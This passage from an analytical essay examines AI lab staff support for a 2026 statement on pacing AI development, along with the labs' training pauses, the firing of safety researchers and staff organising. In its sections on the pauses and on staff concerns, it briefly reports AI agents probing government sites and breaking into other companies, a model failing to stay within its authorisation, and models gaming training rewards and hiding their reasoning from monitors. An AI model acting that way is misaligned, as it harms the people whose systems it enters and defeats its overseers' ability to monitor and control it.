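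Neither of those headcounts dates from July, when the statement appeared. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, and steady growth would put it at about 4,450 in late July, which would mean about 12% of its staff signed. If OpenAI was growing steadily from 4,500 in March towards 8,000 in December, it had about 5,800 staff in late July, and 6% of them signed. On these estimates, Anthropic employees were about twice as likely to sign. The OpenAI estimate depends on an unconfirmed plan, but Anthropic had the higher share of signers on every headcount in the table.

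The comparison with Google is less useful because Trask seems to have used Google DeepMind's headcount, but the list includes people from the rest of the company, such as a security officer in Google's cloud business. The share among DeepMind's own staff must therefore be lower than 1.9%, unless LinkedIn's figure for DeepMind's size is also too high. The comparison with Meta has the same problem on a larger scale, because most of Meta's employees don't work on AI.

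### Two ways to read the shares

On the first reading, the shares of staff who signed look low. Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, and the company announced its support. It had called in June for a way to pause AI development worldwide, so employees who signed were agreeing with company policy, and they could sign anonymously. Even so, about seven in eight employees had not signed by that evening. An employee who won't endorse preparing for a slowdown, even when her chief executive does, seems unlikely to vote for a pause that would halve the value of her stock. The low share is what one would expect if most of the people Anthropic hired in 2025 and 2026 cared less about the dangers of AI than its early staff did.

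Not signing the statement is very weak evidence of an employee's opinion. Some employees would have been on holiday or unaware of the statement. Others may have thought that open letters were for researchers, distrusted the US government, or wanted something stronger. Some may have agreed with every word and never got round to signing.

The share of staff who signed depends on what proportion saw the statement, what proportion of those agreed with it, and what proportion of those who agreed then signed. If 80% of Anthropic's staff saw it, 60% of those agreed and a quarter of those signed, the share would be 12%. If 50% of OpenAI's staff saw it, the same 60% agreed and a fifth of those signed, the share would be 6%, even though opinion was the same at both companies. But OpenAI's share would also be 6% if its staff saw and signed the statement at Anthropic's rates and only 30% agreed with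 it. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell these cases apart.

Employers' attitudes probably also affected the result. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic made supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment and Google hadn't yet responded. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web reports in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A Meta employee's signature may therefore show more conviction than one from Anthropic, where some people may have signed out of loyalty.

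In Mowshowitz's judgement, senior researchers signed at much higher rates than everyone else. Besides the Anthropic co-founders, the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Several people who could make a pause happen also signed, including Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, and OpenAI's leads for pretraining systems and pretraining data. Joseph wrote that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous and that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down. This is some evidence that worry is common among people who run training, but they endorsed a government project and did not promise to refuse any work.

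A few commercial staff are also on the list, including an Anthropic salesperson who deals with the public sector, the company's head of business with small and medium-sized firms, a recruiter, and several people at both labs who bring products to market. Most Anthropic and OpenAI signers gave no job title or the catch-all "Member of Technical Staff", so the list doesn't show what share of the sales staff signed.

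It also omits the date when each person joined, which matters more for the effect of growth. If all 546 Anthropic signers had been there since the end of 2024, they would be at least 58% of the 940 people the company then employed, and nobody hired later would have signed. If staff hired before and after that date signed at the same rate, about 115 signers would be from the earlier group and 430 from the later one. At least one later hire did sign, because Coxon joined in the spring of 2026. A researcher could look up the starting dates of the 867 named signers in a few days and compare the rates. That would leave out the anonymous signers, who may include more new employees because new employees have less standing to protect them.

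### Why earlier letters don't make a trend

Lab employees had signed three notable letters before this one. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees signed the letter that helped bring Altman back. They included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire him days earlier.

The second was the June 2024 letter against non-disparagement agreements. The Hill reports that its 13 signers, six of them anonymous, also asked labs to support "a culture of open criticism". In September 2024, more than 100 current and former lab employees urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. Newsom vetoed the bill, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut those models down.

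| Letter | Request | Signers | Employers' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board should resign and reinstate Altman | More than 700 of 770 OpenAI staff | Executives mostly in favour, board against |
| June 2024 | Labs should let staff speak publicly about risks | 13 current and former staff | OpenAI defended its record and dropped some restrictions |
| September 2024 | California should adopt SB 1047 | More than 100 current and former staff of several labs | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Anthropic cautiously favoured it |
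| July 2026 | The US government should help build tools for pacing AI | 1,134 on the first day | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour |

More than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the first letter, in 2023, and about 6% signed the last, in 2026. The first letter was about who should run the company, so the two shares aren't directly comparable. Across the industry, the number of signatories rose from 13 to more than 100 to 1,134, which would look like a surge of concern.

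Part of that second rise must come from who asked for the signatures and who objected. OpenAI, Google and Meta employees who backed SB 1047 were publicly contradicting their employers over a law that would bind the companies. That took more courage than signing a statement their company had endorsed, so 100 signatures in 2024 could represent as much conviction as several times that number in 2026. The two 2024 letters also included former employees, who don't belong in any lab's headcount.

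Measuring a trend would require using the same wording at two dates. *Pacing the Frontier* could provide the first measurement if its organisers put it to staff again in 2027, with the same choice of anonymity. They would also need to close it after the same number of days, since the total rose by 17% in the first five days.

### What the labs stopped in 2026

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the July statement with "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web. OpenAI had just paused its own model training. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in, the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", had forced the pause, according to the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

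*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, August 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In "Path to Astra" (September 2026), OpenAI said that for two weeks it had halted reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for passing tests) on models it meant to release, and that it had held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's pause was smaller: in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026), it said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

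OpenAI paused again in late September, halting training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

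On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. For a lab three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about half of its lead.

In each case, one lab made the decision while its rivals could carry on. These were therefore small pauses that put the lab at a disadvantage, and they go a little further than Anthropic's stated position that most of its slowing depends on the whole industry. The two companies also stopped some of the same kind of training within weeks of each other in the summer. But each was responding to its own models' break-ins, and neither is known to have stopped because the other did, so the timing may offer only limited comfort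 to an employee who thinks rivals would never follow a pause.

Like a conditional commitment, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra depended on staff to run the tests, find the problem and report it. Management then acted on the result, even though it meant giving up a product. OpenAI lost much of its long-term safety staff in 2024, so it is mildly reassuring that this still worked two years later.

### How staff responded

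There appear to be no reports of employees protesting any of these pauses, but an engineer who resented losing two weeks had little reason to tell a reporter and could move to a faster lab without explaining why. The prominent objections came from outside the labs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the country couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as Axios reports in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. President Trump said later that month that he wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

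Most staff who spoke up wanted more caution. Nine days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring models well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He was an OpenAI executive at the time and is among the people best placed to slow its research. But he was writing about all labs, and he did not say what OpenAI should do if the others kept going.

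By November some employees wanted to go much further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. They worried that models were learning to game their training rewards and hiding their reasoning from the people who monitor them. Some thought these problems could be fixed, and others wanted training halted. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* gives a fuller account of Mills's report.

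That last group is the closest thing on record to employees backing a costly pause by their own lab. The group could be tiny, because OpenAI and Anthropic together employ about 10,000 people or more, and two dozen sources are well under 1% of them. Not all of the sources may be employees. They could also have been describing the views of hundreds of colleagues. It is also unclear whether those who wanted a halt wanted their own company to stop alone.

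According to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios column, Amodei announced his six-week delay six days after Mills's report, and his essay confirmed some of what she had reported. Staff pressure may have contributed to the delay. But Anthropic may equally have decided on it before Mills published, and her sources may have been describing an argument that the cautious side had already partly won.

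#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

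Before three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to an outside safety researcher to disappear, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* in the Hindustan Times. The company suspected them of leaking the designs of its models. They deny it and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had also been raising concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that might make models more capable and harder to understand. Disappearing messages could reflect a leak or ordinary caution, and the public evidence doesn't settle which side is right.

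The three warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on people still at OpenAI, and any such effect may not depend on who is right. Wang had signed the July statement under her own name and added that the world needed "a real slowdown option". There is no sign that OpenAI fired her for doing so, but an employee deciding whether to sign the next letter may not be sure. If a smaller share of OpenAI staff signed that letter, the reason might be fear rather than a change of opinion.

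OpenAI's research managers said they agreed with the three that models' reasoning should stay open to inspection. According to Mediafax's Romanian report *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, David Robinson resigned in the same period, criticising the company's weak risk culture. After these departures, OpenAI had fewer people inside who would argue for a longer pause.

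### Whether the pauses cost employees anything

Employees seem to have lost little from the pauses. OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT throughout, and it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. The pauses stopped training, which brings in money only later. Nobody has reported cuts in pay or jobs because of them. Some researchers probably lost weeks on projects they cared about, and others moved to safety work they may not have wanted.

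Anthropic's shares had been trading for 11 days when Amodei announced the delay, and they rose by more than 10% that day. A rise of that size would add about $4 million to the average employee's stake. The shares had fallen the week before, when Mills's report came out, and other news could have caused both moves. But that Monday's rise gave no support to staff who feared that a delay would ruin them financially.

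A stop in sales is a harder test, and Anthropic had already been through one involuntarily. Nolan reports that it suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls. Its revenue still rose sharply over the year. Employees could blame the government for that interruption, but a pause chosen by management would set colleagues against one another.

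All of this makes the 2026 pauses weak evidence of how staff would respond to a really expensive one. Staff can support a halt to fix a fault and still oppose one that threatens the company. OpenAI's staff had just watched their own agents break into other companies, and a halt of a few weeks looked like a way to fix the problem. Asking them to stop for a year, while Anthropic carried on and buyers abandoned OpenAI's shares, would be very different.

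### Organising a refusal

Nobody has reported a strike at a lab over safety, but some employees have begun to consider organising. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a debate among worried staff over whether to quit or to stay and fight. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports some of those who stay. US labour law gives even two employees acting together over working conditions some protection against dismissal. Staff who struck purely over AI risk would lose that protection, but many safety issues, such as the size of a safety team or the automation of researchers' own jobs, are also workplace issues. According to the post, leading researchers hardly need the law because a company could not easily replace a dozen of them.

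A union could also coordinate workers at different labs. Agreements between labs to slow down may break antitrust law, and the post argues that agreements between their workers get less scrutiny. If OpenAI's managers said they had to adopt a risky design before Anthropic did, its staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would also refuse to build it.

One engineer opposed a pause by her own lab because she expected its rival to carry on. She might change her mind if the rival's pretraining team promised to stop work, provided she believed that they would keep the promise and that their managers couldn't continue without them.
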